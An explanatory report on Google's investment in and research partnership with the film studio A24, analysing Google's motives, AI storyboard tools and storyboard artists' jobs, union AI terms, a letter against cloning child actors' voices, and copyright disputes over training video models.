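Google is trying the same thing with students. The Ankler's *USC to NYU* reports that film schools are adding AI to grants, software access and courses, often in partnership with companies such as Google, Adobe and Runway. It calls this "seed investment" in the next generation of Hollywood creators and executives. Schools have good reason to accept because their graduates may need the skills, but students who learn on Google's software also become likely customers.

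In January 2026 Google's charitable arm gave the Sundance Institute, which supports independent filmmakers, $2 million to train more than 100,000 artists in basic AI skills. That comes to

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}=\$20$$

per artist at most. Some of the money will pay for scholarships to Google's own courses, according to Lane. Twenty dollars buys an introduction at best, so Google also runs Flow Sessions, in which a smaller group of filmmakers gets mentoring and unlimited use of Flow.

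Google already has plenty of users. People had made more than 275 million clips in Flow by October 2025, five months after its launch, according to The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 update delivers sharper visuals*. But Google has far fewer well-known directors who choose to use its tools, and A24 works with many of the directors younger filmmakers admire.

But the deal doesn't seem to commit any of A24's artists. Showbiz411 (2026) quotes the *Journal* as saying that the partners "hope" to include them, and one of the two artists the *Journal* mentioned was Kane Parsons, who would like generative AI to disappear. The agreement is also non-exclusive, and even established users can abandon a tool. Many professional editors left Apple's Final Cut Pro after a 2011 redesign removed features they relied on.

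### Borrowing A24's reputation

Barmack argues in The Ankler that people use Google's products constantly but barely think of it as a brand, while A24's logo alone can make them curious about a film. He sees this, rather than the quality of its models, as Google's problem. He thinks Google is borrowing the studio's credibility to make its AI plans feel "cooler, safer and more inevitable", and that A24 bears all the risks.

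Google's earlier projects give some support to the first part of this. In 2025 it emerged that Google had started 100 Zeros, a film and television initiative with the management and production company Range Media Partners. It reportedly aimed to get Google's products and a friendlier picture of technology into popular entertainment. Google and Range also run AI on Screen, which funds short films about AI that are made without using AI. The first, *Sweetwater*, is about digitally preserving the memory of a loved one.

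AI on Screen is a small exception to Google's retreat from commissioning. It can't teach DeepMind much about video models because its films don't use them. Its value to Google must therefore lie mostly in its effect on how people see AI. Google presumably sees some value in A24's approval for the same reason.

Barmack also argues that the deal could hurt A24 more than Google. In *A24's Google deal tests whether a cult brand can ever really scale*, Rucker writes that A24's fans treat its brand as "a personality trait". If they come to see A24 as just another company, it could lose some of its ability to draw people to odd films by unknown directors. Google has less to lose, because few people would stop using its search engine if A24 became less fashionable.

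Google would also lose if A24's fans turned against the studio, because A24's reputation would be worth less to it and its stake might lose value. The State of Brand cites *Variety*'s report that about 85% of the opening-weekend audience for *Backrooms* was under 35, and a Pew survey in which about half of adults under 30 thought AI would harm society.

This reply shows that Google also bears some risk. But Google would lose a small investment and some goodwill it didn't have before, whereas A24 could lose the main thing that sets it apart from other studios. Barmack overstates the point, but he is right that A24 has more to lose.

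The deal doesn't seem to have hurt A24 much so far. *Backrooms* had taken $277 million in ticket sales when the companies announced the deal, according to Showbiz411, and went on to reach a total of about $400 million. That is a weak test, because the film was already a hit and its director is a well-known critic of AI. A better test would be a new A24 film whose director openly used DeepMind's tools.

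The deal is also a rather lukewarm endorsement of Google's models. The terms made public don't require A24 or its directors to promote them, and A24 has already said it isn't keen on the generative AI now appearing in films.

### Selling tools and computing power

Google charges for its video models by subscription or by the second. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a 30% price cut in November. Developers now pay $0.07 per second of video at 720p, a fairly low resolution, according to ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026).

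At that price even a very demanding film would bring in little. Suppose a director generated every second of a 100-minute film and made 50 attempts at each:

$$6{,}000\text{ seconds}\times 50\times \$0.07=\$21{,}000.$$

If A24 did this for 20 films a year, Google would earn $420,000. Cinema resolution and customised models would cost more, but even at a hundred times the price, Google would earn $42 million, or 0.07% of YouTube's 2025 revenue of more than $60 billion.

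A24 may not be a paying customer. It reportedly gets access to DeepMind's infrastructure as part of the deal, so its use of the models could cost Google money at first. Google has also invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic buys computing from Google on an enormous scale, which A24 Labs could not do.

The larger market for Google's video models is outside film. Advertisers and online video creators need far more clips than A24 does, and other software companies resell Google's models. Google Cloud lists Adobe, which offers Omni in its Firefly software, among its business customers. If A24's directors help DeepMind fix continuity, a company making a series of car advertisements will benefit too. A24 could increase Google's sales considerably without buying much itself, but only if its feedback improves the models.

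### A profit on the stake

Google will make money on its stake if A24 becomes more valuable and Google can sell. The investment is reasonable, since Thrive Capital, which invests to make a profit, put about as much into A24 in 2024.

A film studio's results are unpredictable, though. Showbiz411 gives the budget of *Backrooms* as only $10 million, but counts eight disappointments among A24's releases in the first half of 2026, including *The Death of Robin Hood*, which took $2.6 million that weekend. One cheap hit can pay for many failures, but a studio can't count on having one every year.

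What Google gains could depend as much on the terms of its shares as on A24's films. Investors in private companies often get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything from a sale. If Google has these, it could recover its $75 million even if A24 sold for less than its last valuation. Neither company has said what kind of shares Google holds.

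If the stake doubled in value, Google would gain $75 million, about what YouTube earned every 11 hours in 2025. A profit of that size is probably not why Google chose a film studio.

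## Whether AI tools help film workers or replace them

A24 Labs' storyboard tool is a good test of whether AI can help film workers without replacing them. Its pictures won't appear on screen, but artists are paid to draw storyboards. If the tool lets directors make storyboards alone, it helps the directors, but an artist may lose several weeks' work.

### What storyboard artists do

A storyboard artist reads the script, talks to the director and draws each scene as a series of shots. The drawings show where the actors stand, how much of them is in the frame and the camera angle. The Art Directors Guild's *Join* page lists this work among the duties of its illustrators, who show "the sequence, action, and composition of a scene". The guild is the union for most people who design live-action films in Hollywood.

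The drawings also help everyone else prepare. Cal State Long Beach's *CSULB art grads illustrate the storyboards that bring Hollywood blockbusters to life* (2026) calls them visual blueprints. A stunt coordinator can see from them how far someone has to fall, and a producer can see how many extras a street needs. The plan keeps changing, though, and *AnimAgents* (2025) notes that animation studios frequently reorder the drawings.

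A live-action production may hire one storyboard artist for a few weeks, often just for the action and effects scenes. An animated film needs a team of storyboard artists for much longer, because animators build every shot from the storyboard.

### How an AI tool makes a storyboard

In an invented scene, Nora sits alone in her kitchen at night with a letter in front of her. Her brother Tom comes in from the rain, sees the letter and stops. She pushes it across the table to him.

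A typical tool first uses a language model to split the scene into shots. In *Camera Artist* (2026), one AI agent (a model with a particular job) expands the script and divides it into scenes, and another plans the shots one by one. Before adding a shot, the second agent goes through the earlier ones and decides whether it has reached the start, middle or end of the scene. This should stop it from introducing Nora twice or finishing before Tom arrives. It also chooses the framing, lighting and camera movement. For the kitchen scene, the shot list might look like this:

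| Shot | What we see | Size and angle | Camera | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora at the table with the letter, a glass back door behind her | Wide, eye level | Still | 6 |
| 2 | Tom comes in, soaked, and stops | Head to foot, eye level | Still | 4 |
| 3 | Nora's hand pushes the letter across the table | Close-up, from above | Follows her hand | 3 |
| 4 | Tom's face as he recognises the handwriting | Close-up, slightly from below | Moves in slowly | 5 |

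The research tool in *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026) stores the details of each shot in separate fields. To request a picture, it combines the details that matter in a still image, such as camera angle and shot size, with information about the character and drawing style. A director who wants to see a shot from above can change one entry without rewriting the whole description.

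Nora, Tom and the kitchen also have to look the same in every picture, so tools commonly make one reference picture of each character and place and attach it to every request. The shot list has to be consistent too. *InfinityStory* (2026) restricts its planner to a fixed list of characters and records who enters and leaves. It counted an entrance as a failure if the character was already partly visible in the first frame, so shot 2 would fail if it began with Tom's sleeve in the doorway.

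*CineVision* (2025) starts by searching a large database of existing films for images that fit the script. It is meant to help a director and cinematographer agree on things like lighting before they reach the set.

Some tools could also warn the crew about practical problems, a few of which are clear from the shot list alone. Shots 1 and 2 both show the back door, so the crew needs artificial rain outside it, and Tom needs several dry sets of the same clothes for retakes.

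Other problems only appear once someone measures the room. Shot 2 shows Tom from head to foot, so the picture has to cover about 2 metres from top to bottom. With a 35 mm lens and a camera whose sensor is 13.5 mm high, which is fairly typical, the camera has to stand

$$\frac{35\text{ mm}}{13.5\text{ mm}}\times 2\text{ m}\approx 5.2\text{ m}$$

away from him. If the kitchen is 4 metres long, the crew must remove a wall, show less of Tom or use a wider lens. A 24 mm lens needs only about 3.6 metres, but it makes the room look deeper.

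An image model can draw shot 2 anyway, because it has no measurements of the kitchen. A tool that only makes pictures can therefore produce images of shots nobody can film. Catching the mistake requires a 3D model of the set or an artist experienced enough to suspect it.

A good artist might also ask whether the audience should notice the letter before Tom does. If the scene began with Tom in the rain, watching Nora through the glass, it would be about his dread instead of hers. A language model can suggest this version too, but somebody has to ask for alternatives and recognise the best one.

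### What is known about A24's tool

A24 has said little about how its own tool works. The tool was already in development when Google and A24 announced their deal, according to The Next Web. It isn't known whether it starts from a script, a director's sketches or a 3D set, or whether it warns about practical problems. A24 also hasn't said who will use it. The tool could help storyboard artists work faster, but if directors use it themselves, they could stop needing to hire storyboard artists.

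Belsky's promise to avoid "prompted generation" is hard to keep with a storyboard tool. *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* describes one in which the user fills in fields, but the software still assembles a prompt for an image model. A24 would keep the promise more convincingly if its tool started from a director's rough drawings, as DeepMind's researchers started from rough animation for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*.

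### Scorsese and the Art Directors Guild

Martin Scorsese is the best-known director to use AI for storyboards. On 2 June 2026 he announced that he had become an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German start-up that makes the FLUX image model (Kaye, *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for “Turning His Back” on Artists*, 2026). In a promotional video, he instructs the model to depict a wintry town in Eastern Europe (PetaPixel, *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs*, 2026).

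Scorsese wants to save time as well as show colleagues what he has in mind, according to his statement in Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*. "Time costs money," he said of the period before filming.

FLUX may do work that film companies pay illustrators to do, even though Scorsese said he has made his own storyboards for 70 years. *Scorsese Embraces AI Storyboarding But Guilds Call It 'Betrayal' of Human Craft* (Sances, 2026) describes a detailed street scene that FLUX produced in seconds. That scene is closer to concept art, the finished paintings that establish how a film will look, than to a storyboard.

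On 9 June the Art Directors Guild accused Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" who had helped him. The guild argued that FLUX bypasses its member illustrators, art directors and set designers, and that AI developers likely built such models from artists' work without their consent. The concept artist Karla Ortiz said Scorsese had thrown every storyboard artist he ever worked with "under the bus", Sances reports.

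Scorsese would still work with designers, and he expects them to "build on" the pictures. But they would start after he had used FLUX to decide much of how the scene looks. The guild's objection is therefore partly about who gets to contribute ideas, and it would apply even if nobody lost a job.

ScreenHub's *A24 and Google have partnered to develop AI filmmaking tools* offers some support for this from video games. Lucy Mutimer, a game developer and artist, told ScreenHub that colleagues' rough sketches show her what they are thinking and often give her new ideas. She said that starting with a fully rendered picture takes away the art team's time to experiment. Film crews may work differently, but a beautiful image can end a discussion too early in any medium.

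Scorsese's enthusiasm should carry slightly less weight. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* notes that he met Black Forest Labs through BroadLight Capital, an investment firm his manager co-founded. The Next Web linked FLUX to storyboards for his next film, but TheWrap found it unclear whether he had used the tool to prepare *What Happens at Night*.

### Whether Hollywood has 2,000 storyboard artists

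Some reports of the A24 deal mentioned a particular number of people at risk. Engadget's *A24 takes on Google money to build AI tools* put it at "at least 2,000 working storyboard artists", and SiliconANGLE's *Google forms research partnership with A24 Films* (2026) gave about 2,000. Neither gave a source. (SiliconANGLE also credits Jared Kushner with founding Thrive Capital, which was his brother Joshua's doing, so it may not have checked everything.)

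Official statistics don't settle whether AI tools help film workers or replace them. O*NET OnLine's *Fine Artists, Including Painters, Sculptors, and Illustrators*, the US government's description of the occupation, groups illustrators with muralists and blacksmiths.

Union membership gives a rough check. In 2009 the Art Directors Guild absorbed two smaller unions, one for illustrators and matte artists and the other for set designers and model makers. Its membership rose from 1,500 to 2,000, according to Verrier (2009), in *Art directors guild absorbs two smaller craft unions*. Those four crafts together thus made up about a quarter of the enlarged guild. It had 2,966 members in 2025, so if the proportion hasn't changed, they now number

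$$2{,}966\times 0.25\approx 740.$$

Storyboard artists are only some of those 740, perhaps a few hundred.

Animation employs many more storyboard artists. The Animation Guild represents more than 5,000 people in all its crafts, according to Animation Magazine. Even if all 740 people in the other guild's four crafts drew storyboards, about 1,260 of those 5,000, or a quarter, would have to do so too for the total to reach 2,000. That's possible, and some artists belong to no union, so 2,000 may be roughly right for film and television including animation. But it is probably several times too high for live-action films, which are most of what A24 makes.

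### Better films or fewer paid hours

Belsky says his aim is not to make films cheaper or faster, but ScreenHub pointed out that he did not say what would happen to existing storyboard artists. By contrast, Lai (2026), who works on media strategy at Google Cloud, argues in *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn’t on Screen* that AI is best used to speed up workflows.

Suppose a tool cuts the storyboard hours for each film by 60%. If studios made $n$ films with $h$ hours of storyboarding each, they paid for $nh$ hours. Each film now needs $0.4h$, so the new number of films, $n'$, has to satisfy

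$$n'\times 0.4h=nh,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n'=\frac{n}{0.4}=2.5n.$$

Studios would need to make two and a half times as many films to keep the total hours the same. A24, which handles 18 to 20 films a year, would have to handle 45 to 50.

The savings on storyboards could not pay for enough new films to replace the lost storyboard work. If storyboards account for 0.5% of a film's budget, a generous guess for many live-action films, a tool that cuts storyboard hours by 60% saves 0.3% of the budget. A studio that spent all its savings on new films could make about three more for every 1,000, and its total storyboard hours would still fall by almost 60%.

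A large increase in the number of films would require savings in nearly every department. Even if studios reinvested those savings, audiences would need time to watch the additional films. This is a serious problem for the idea that AI will protect jobs by making more films affordable.

The argument that AI tools help film workers is stronger for small films. Woods (2026), a producer who worked with Harmony Korine on *Kids* and *Gummo*, asks in *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* what AI could let filmmakers put on screen that they couldn't before. A director who can't afford a storyboard artist takes nobody's job by using an AI tool to storyboard. If better planning helps that film get made, its actors and crew gain work.

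Belsky's goal also allows for A24 to keep paying an artist for the same number of weeks and ask for two or three versions of each scene, or ask the artist to storyboard quiet scenes that directors usually skip. Belsky may be sincere, but he doesn't set every film's budget. The film might improve, but A24 would have to keep paying for time it could save, on every film, including those over budget.

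Paid hours are also an imperfect measure of how AI tools affect artists. The Animation Guild's *2025 2028 MOA Sony Pictures Animation Inc* (2026) lets some better-paid weekly employees agree to be "on-call", which exempts them from the usual overtime rules on scheduled workdays. A faster tool might shorten their days for the same pay or lead the studio to ask for more drawings. They lose income if the studio hires them for fewer weeks.

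*Story Artists ask for your Support*, an appeal hosted by the film crews' union IATSE, describes how storyboard artists in animation took on writing, timing, 3D work and sound design while other jobs, such as character layout, nearly disappeared. Their pay did not rise to match. AI could likewise leave a few artists doing the work of several departments. Those who remain would benefit only if they could negotiate a share of the savings.

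### What has happened to film employment

Film workers have already lost many jobs, though probably not mainly to AI. According to Duke University, Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026.

The decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. October 2022 was near the end of the streaming boom and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023, strikes by writers and actors stopped most scripted American production for months, and afterwards the streaming services ordered fewer series. Image models could produce rough storyboards by 2022, so some artists may have lost work to AI early on, but OpenAI didn't show its video model, Sora, until February 2024.

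Some of the work also moved. A production that leaves Los Angeles for London counts as a loss in the county's figures, even if it employs just as many people in London. The Visual Effects Society's *2025 Georgia Job & Wage Survey Results* suggests that other American states are also losing work to other countries. Georgia attracted many productions with tax credits, yet the survey lists work moving abroad, along with strikes and AI, as a pressure on the state's visual effects, animation and games workers. The survey had only 112 respondents, and listing these pressures doesn't show how much each one contributed.

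The merger of Paramount and Warner can't explain any of the drop in employment up to February 2026, because it closed in October 2026. It could reduce employment later if the merged company makes fewer films once its promised minimums expire. Skydance's takeover of Paramount in 2025 came early enough to have had some effect, but mergers usually cut office jobs first.

Membership of the Art Directors Guild fell from 3,492 in 2022 to 2,966 in 2025, according to Sances. That is a loss of

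$$\frac{3{,}492-2{,}966}{3{,}492}\approx 15\%.$$

If AI had been the main cause of job losses, the guild's illustrators and designers would probably have suffered more than drivers or electricians. However, the guild's membership fell 15%, while production jobs fell 35%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people often keep their union membership while out of work, but they give no indication that AI hit the guild's crafts especially hard before 2026.

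In early 2024, Context's *Hollywood animation, VFX unions fight AI job cut threat* reported an estimate that generative AI would disrupt more than 100,000 of the 550,000 U.S. film, television and animation jobs by 2026. "Disrupt" is as vague as "adversely affect" in the survey Schube cited, so it is hard to say whether the forecast came true.

The detailed official figures also lag behind the technology. The newest federal wage data in Adobe's 2026 survey of creative occupations describe May 2025, a year before Gemini Omni and FLUX's association with Scorsese. The best evidence would be storyboard hours per film on productions of similar size. Studios contribute to the crew unions' pension and health plans by the hour, so the plans' records might contain this information. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the most reasonable view is that falling production and work moving elsewhere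 caused most of the losses so far, but that AI will be a larger threat to storyboard artists in the future.

### What the union contracts cover

Union contracts place some limits on AI, but storyboard artists get less protection from them than writers, actors or directors do. A24 isn't a member of the alliance that bargains for the major studios, although its productions often sign the same union agreements. These are the main terms from the last full round of bargaining, in 2023 and 2024:

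| Agreement | Main AI terms | Would it cover A24's storyboard tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | A company can't treat AI as a writer or make a writer use it, and must tell writers when it gives them AI-written material | Only if the tool also writes or changes the script |
| Actors, 2023 | A company generally needs an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica | Probably not, because a storyboard isn't a performance |
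| Directors, 2023 | AI can't take over members' duties, and a company must consult the director before using it for creative work | Yes, but the term protects the director |
| Crews, 2024 | Companies may use AI, but can't require a worker to write prompts if this displaces another covered worker | Yes, but only in some cases |

The first three contracts expired in May or June 2026, so the terms now in force may be stricter. But they would have to change a great deal to help storyboard artists, because those artists belong to other unions. The crews' agreement, which runs until July 2027, is the important one for live-action artists.

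Its rule about prompts has a large gap. The rule would protect an art department assistant whom a studio told to generate storyboards in place of an illustrator. But it doesn't seem to stop a director from generating them personally, because the director isn't a crew member and isn't being forced. Scorsese did this with FLUX, and directors may use A24's tool the same way.

The writers' terms could also matter for storyboard tools, because some of these tools generate text as well as pictures. The one in *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* can write a complete short story before planning the shots, and the first agent in *Camera Artist* expands the script. A24 would need to keep such features out of its tool, or follow the rules for AI-written material when it gives the resulting text to a writer.

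A voluntary agreement is also unlikely to fill the gap. *First Look* (Rushfield, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a group of filmmakers, actors, executives and technologists convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy published a framework that favours human-controlled AI. But a director who makes storyboards alone with an AI tool controls the tool and still replaces the storyboard artist.

### The letter about child actors' voices

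Voice actors face a more direct kind of replacement, because a studio can use recordings of their voices to generate new lines. The *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026), about *Peppa Pig*, addresses this practice. The letter is dated 22 June, the day Google and A24 announced their deal, and The Week covered it in July.

The Agents of Young Performers Association, a British group, drafted the letter. It refers to a major studio with a long-running animated children's series but doesn't name *Peppa Pig* or its owner, Hasbro. Deadline identified the series, according to The A.V. Club's *Peppa Pig in hot ham water*. The letter collected 2,042 signatures, of which 1,779 were verified.

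The disputed clause would apply to all the franchise's commercial products, and the signatories say the studio refused to remove it. They want every agreement involving a child's voice to fully exclude AI. They argue that children can't give fully informed legal consent, and that a parent's approval shouldn't become a permanent licence to clone the child's voice.

Producers of a long-running series also have a reason to want such a clause because children's voices change. Several girls have voiced Peppa since 2004. A clone could keep one girl's voice in use after she grows up, and the next girl would not get the part. The clause could be meant for something narrower, such as lines for toys and apps, but the signatories are right that a broad licence would allow both.

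American actors have won some protection on AI. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, announced its first animation voice contract with AI terms. It covers television and streaming but not animated films for cinemas, and it wouldn't normally apply to a British production. Industry insiders say clauses like the one in the letter are already becoming common, according to Creative Bloq's *Peppa Pig faces its biggest controversy since its infamous banned episode*.

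Parents can refuse the clause, though their child may lose the part. Storyboard artists don't have that choice, because a studio can replace their drawings with AI without copying the style of anyone it employs.

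## Whether Google's video models were trained with consent

Google trained its video models partly on YouTube videos. Uploaders had accepted YouTube's terms, which give them no way to refuse AI training by Google. The company has said much less about where the rest of its footage came from. The deal excludes A24's library, but that protects only A24's films, and critics mostly object to the use of everyone else's.

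### Training, tuning and output

Permission can matter at three stages:

| Stage | What happens | Whose permission is at issue | Does the A24 exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | The developer copies a huge amount of video, and the model learns from it | The owners of that video | Only for films A24 would have supplied |
| Tuning | The developer trains the model further on a partner's material | The partner, and perhaps its performers | Yes, for A24's library |
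| Output | A user asks for a clip | The owner of any character in it, and any performer it imitates | No |

The animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* depended on the first two stages. The tuning used paintings by the film's production designer, but Veo could animate them only because it had already learned from other people's video how things move. If A24's storyboard tool runs on a DeepMind model, it will rely on that earlier training too, even if Google never sees any A24 footage.

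Lionsgate's private model also builds on Runway's earlier training. 404 Media reported on that training using an internal spreadsheet that listed pirated films as well as YouTube videos.

The protection in A24's deal is narrow. The deal reportedly keeps Kane Parsons's film *Backrooms* from Google, but not his YouTube series, on which the film is based. There is no evidence that Google trained on the series.

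### What Google has disclosed

In June 2025, CNBC reported that Google was using YouTube videos to train Gemini and Veo 3. TechSpot's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* reports that Google confirmed this, but said it used only a subset of videos and honoured its agreements with particular creators and media companies. A large studio may therefore have negotiated an exemption that an ordinary uploader can't get.

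Even a small subset would be enormous. YouTube has more than 20 billion videos, and 1% of them would come to 2.3 billion minutes, according to a copy of CNBC's report in Newsio (2025). That is

$$\frac{2.3\text{ billion minutes}}{60}\approx 38\text{ million hours},$$

or nearly 1,300 times the rough estimate of 30,000 hours for Lionsgate's library. Google hasn't said whether it used more or less than 1%.

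YouTube's terms give Google some basis for claiming permission. Uploaders grant YouTube a royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, according to Analytics Insight's *Is Google Using YouTube's Video Library for AI Training?*. In September 2024 YouTube wrote that it might use videos to "improve the product experience", including through AI, as TheWrap notes. Most people would probably take that to mean better recommendations or captions, not a model that makes competing videos. According to Dataconomy (2025), Mark Lezama, a lawyer at Knobbe Martens, thinks creators may be able to argue that accepting the terms did not license AI training. Google also relies on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

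Another weakness of the terms, which matters more for film, is that they bind only the uploader. Someone who posts a fight scene from a film they don't own can't license it to anyone. YouTube's Content ID system finds many such clips. Studios often leave them up and collect the advertising money, but that doesn't amount to agreeing to AI training.

Creators can stop other companies, such as Apple and Nvidia, from using their videos for AI, so the lack of an equivalent setting for Google is a choice. In 2024 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that using YouTube videos to train Sora would clearly break the platform's terms. Google can consistently hold outsiders to terms that give YouTube itself more freedom, but this gives creators no more say over how Google uses their videos.

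Google's technical documents add little. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) doesn't list the sources of the training data and refers readers to the Veo 3 card. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site, a European rule has required new general-purpose models to come with a public summary of their training data since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

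Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and doesn't list Veo or Omni. It describes the video used as including "performances, video clips, and video effects". It doesn't name YouTube, and it describes the main websites crawled as educational, government, legal and research sites, which seem unlikely sources of video effects.

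California also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material, but not the full datasets, according to CADE Project's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*. A director could read a summary that met either rule and still not know whether Google had used a particular film.

Google has confirmed that it trains its models on YouTube videos, but not how many or from which channels. It also hasn't said whether it removes film clips that people uploaded without permission, or which media companies have agreements that keep their videos out. Its 2025 confirmation covered Veo 3 and Gemini. Google probably continued the practice with Omni, since YouTube said in 2025 that it had always used its videos to improve Google's products.

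### Disney's demand to Google

In December 2025, the same week it announced its agreement with OpenAI, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reports that Disney accused Google of infringement on a "massive scale". According to Cartoon Brew, the letter accused Google of copying Disney's films to train AI models and distributing the results.

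Dataconomy reports that Disney wanted Google to stop generating its characters, stop training on its work and add safeguards against future use. Google replied that its training data came from the public web and that it hadn't trained its models specifically on Disney's property. That is a weak denial, since the public web is full of Disney trailers, clips and pictures. A model that can draw Elsa from *Frozen* on request has almost certainly learned from images of her.

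By February 2026, Google had started to block Disney's characters, and Gemini was refusing requests for Elsa, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". WDWNT's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* found that the block was only partial. GizChina's *No more Disney characters with Gemini, Nano Banana has new filters* found it stricter, but noted that Google's image model, Nano Banana, would still draw Shrek, who belongs to Universal's DreamWorks, so Google seems to have blocked only the characters of the company that complained.

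Disney therefore got part of what it wanted on what the models produce, but no public concession on training. Disney doesn't appear to have sued Google since. Google also said it was developing AI controls similar to Content ID, which could help smaller copyright owners if they can use them without legal resources like Disney's.

### Why training and output are separate legal questions

When a developer trains a video model, it copies whole films onto its computers. The public never sees these copies, but the legal question is whether the developer was allowed to make them. When the model generates a clip of Darth Vader, the legal questions are whether the clip is too similar to a protected character and who is responsible for it.

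Training and output raise separate legal questions, and a company could win on one and lose on the other. If a developer trained a model only on licensed footage, and a user uploaded a picture of Darth Vader and asked to see him dance, the clip might infringe copyright even though the training was lawful. If another developer trained on every Disney film without permission but blocked its model from generating any Disney character, Disney could still sue over the copies the developer made for training.

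According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, a court can judge the copying of a whole dataset together, but studios may have to argue about each output separately because outputs vary. The lawyer Randall McCarthy says in the article that an AI image may not be the user's finished work, and that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". That argument would help an artist who used the image as a rough draft more than a company selling subscriptions to people who want pictures of Darth Vader.

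Matthew Sag, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that the case for training on unlicensed work is "very strong", but that it starts to crumble if a model memorises and reproduces its training data. Disney's complaint about pictures of Elsa is therefore also potentially useful evidence about how Google trained its models.

### The studios' lawsuits

The main film case is against Midjourney, which makes image and video models. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) accuses the company of copying their work and of being responsible for copying by its users. Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit, and the court is hearing the two together.

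Midjourney says its model learns much as people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques instead of memorising pictures. Graphic Policy (2025) reports that Midjourney calls the training fair use and blames its users for any infringement. The company also pointed out that dozens of its subscribers had Disney and Universal email addresses.

That last point has not helped Midjourney much so far. In June 2026 the court refused to treat the studios' own use of AI as an admission that Midjourney's technology is transformative, meaning that it puts the originals to a new use. The studios must hand over some documents about AI-generated material meant for consumers, because these are relevant to the market for their characters. But they don't have to disclose the test prompts they left out of their complaints (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*).

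Tushnet thinks this makes it harder to find out how much effort it took to get the model to produce a copied character. The court answered that the test prompts were a tiny part of a case about tens of millions of subscribers' prompts.

In July Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. It argued that a company isn't liable merely because some customers misuse its service, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). It relied on a March Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' piracy. The studios replied that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement, Law360 reports. Even if Midjourney wins this point, the studios can still pursue their claim that Midjourney itself copied their work.

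The most useful order for the studios came on 29 September. It requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into Google Cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The lawyers should then be able to search for particular films. No one outside Google is known to have such access to Veo's training data. A lawsuit may reveal far more than the European or Californian rules do, though only to the people involved.

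In October the court still had not decided Midjourney's July request, and it has yet to rule on fair use.

The same studios are also suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax advertised a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) observes that this was likely to attract Hollywood's lawyers. On 22 May 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The judge found it plausible that generating near-perfect versions of famous characters made MiniMax liable both for its own copying and for its users'. The ruling doesn't decide whether MiniMax is in fact liable.

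Google also faces a lawsuit over generative AI, brought by writers and visual artists rather than the studios. The case's schedule was on hold in March, according to *Summary Judgment Calendar for AI copyright cases* (2026) on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. These cases can take years. The photo agency Getty's American suit against Stability AI, an image-model developer, is set for trial in January 2028, according to the blog's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

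### The argument over fair use

American courts weigh four factors in deciding whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the original's market. AI developers rely mostly on the first, arguing that a model learns from works instead of reproducing them, which is a new purpose. They also say that a model has to copy whole works to learn. Copyright doesn't protect style, so a model can learn what a gloomy thriller looks like without taking anything the director owns.

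Rights holders rely mostly on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. They say that developers copy their work without a licence and then sell products that compete with it. A studio that once bought stock footage of a city at night can now generate it instead, perhaps with a model that learned from the same footage. Some rights holders also argue what lawyers call market dilution, that AI work can flood a market and reduce everyone's sales even if no clip copies a particular film.

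The early rulings point in different directions, partly because the facts differ:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court held that copying legal summaries to train an AI tool was not fair use, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains. Ross was building a competing legal research service.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had legally bought, according to Wallis (2025). Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.
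- Meta won a similar case in June 2025, but the judge thought market dilution could defeat other developers if authors brought better evidence.

How a developer got its copies can therefore matter as much as what it did with them. This probably helps Google with videos that their owners uploaded, because YouTube holds those copies lawfully. It helps less with film clips that someone else posted.

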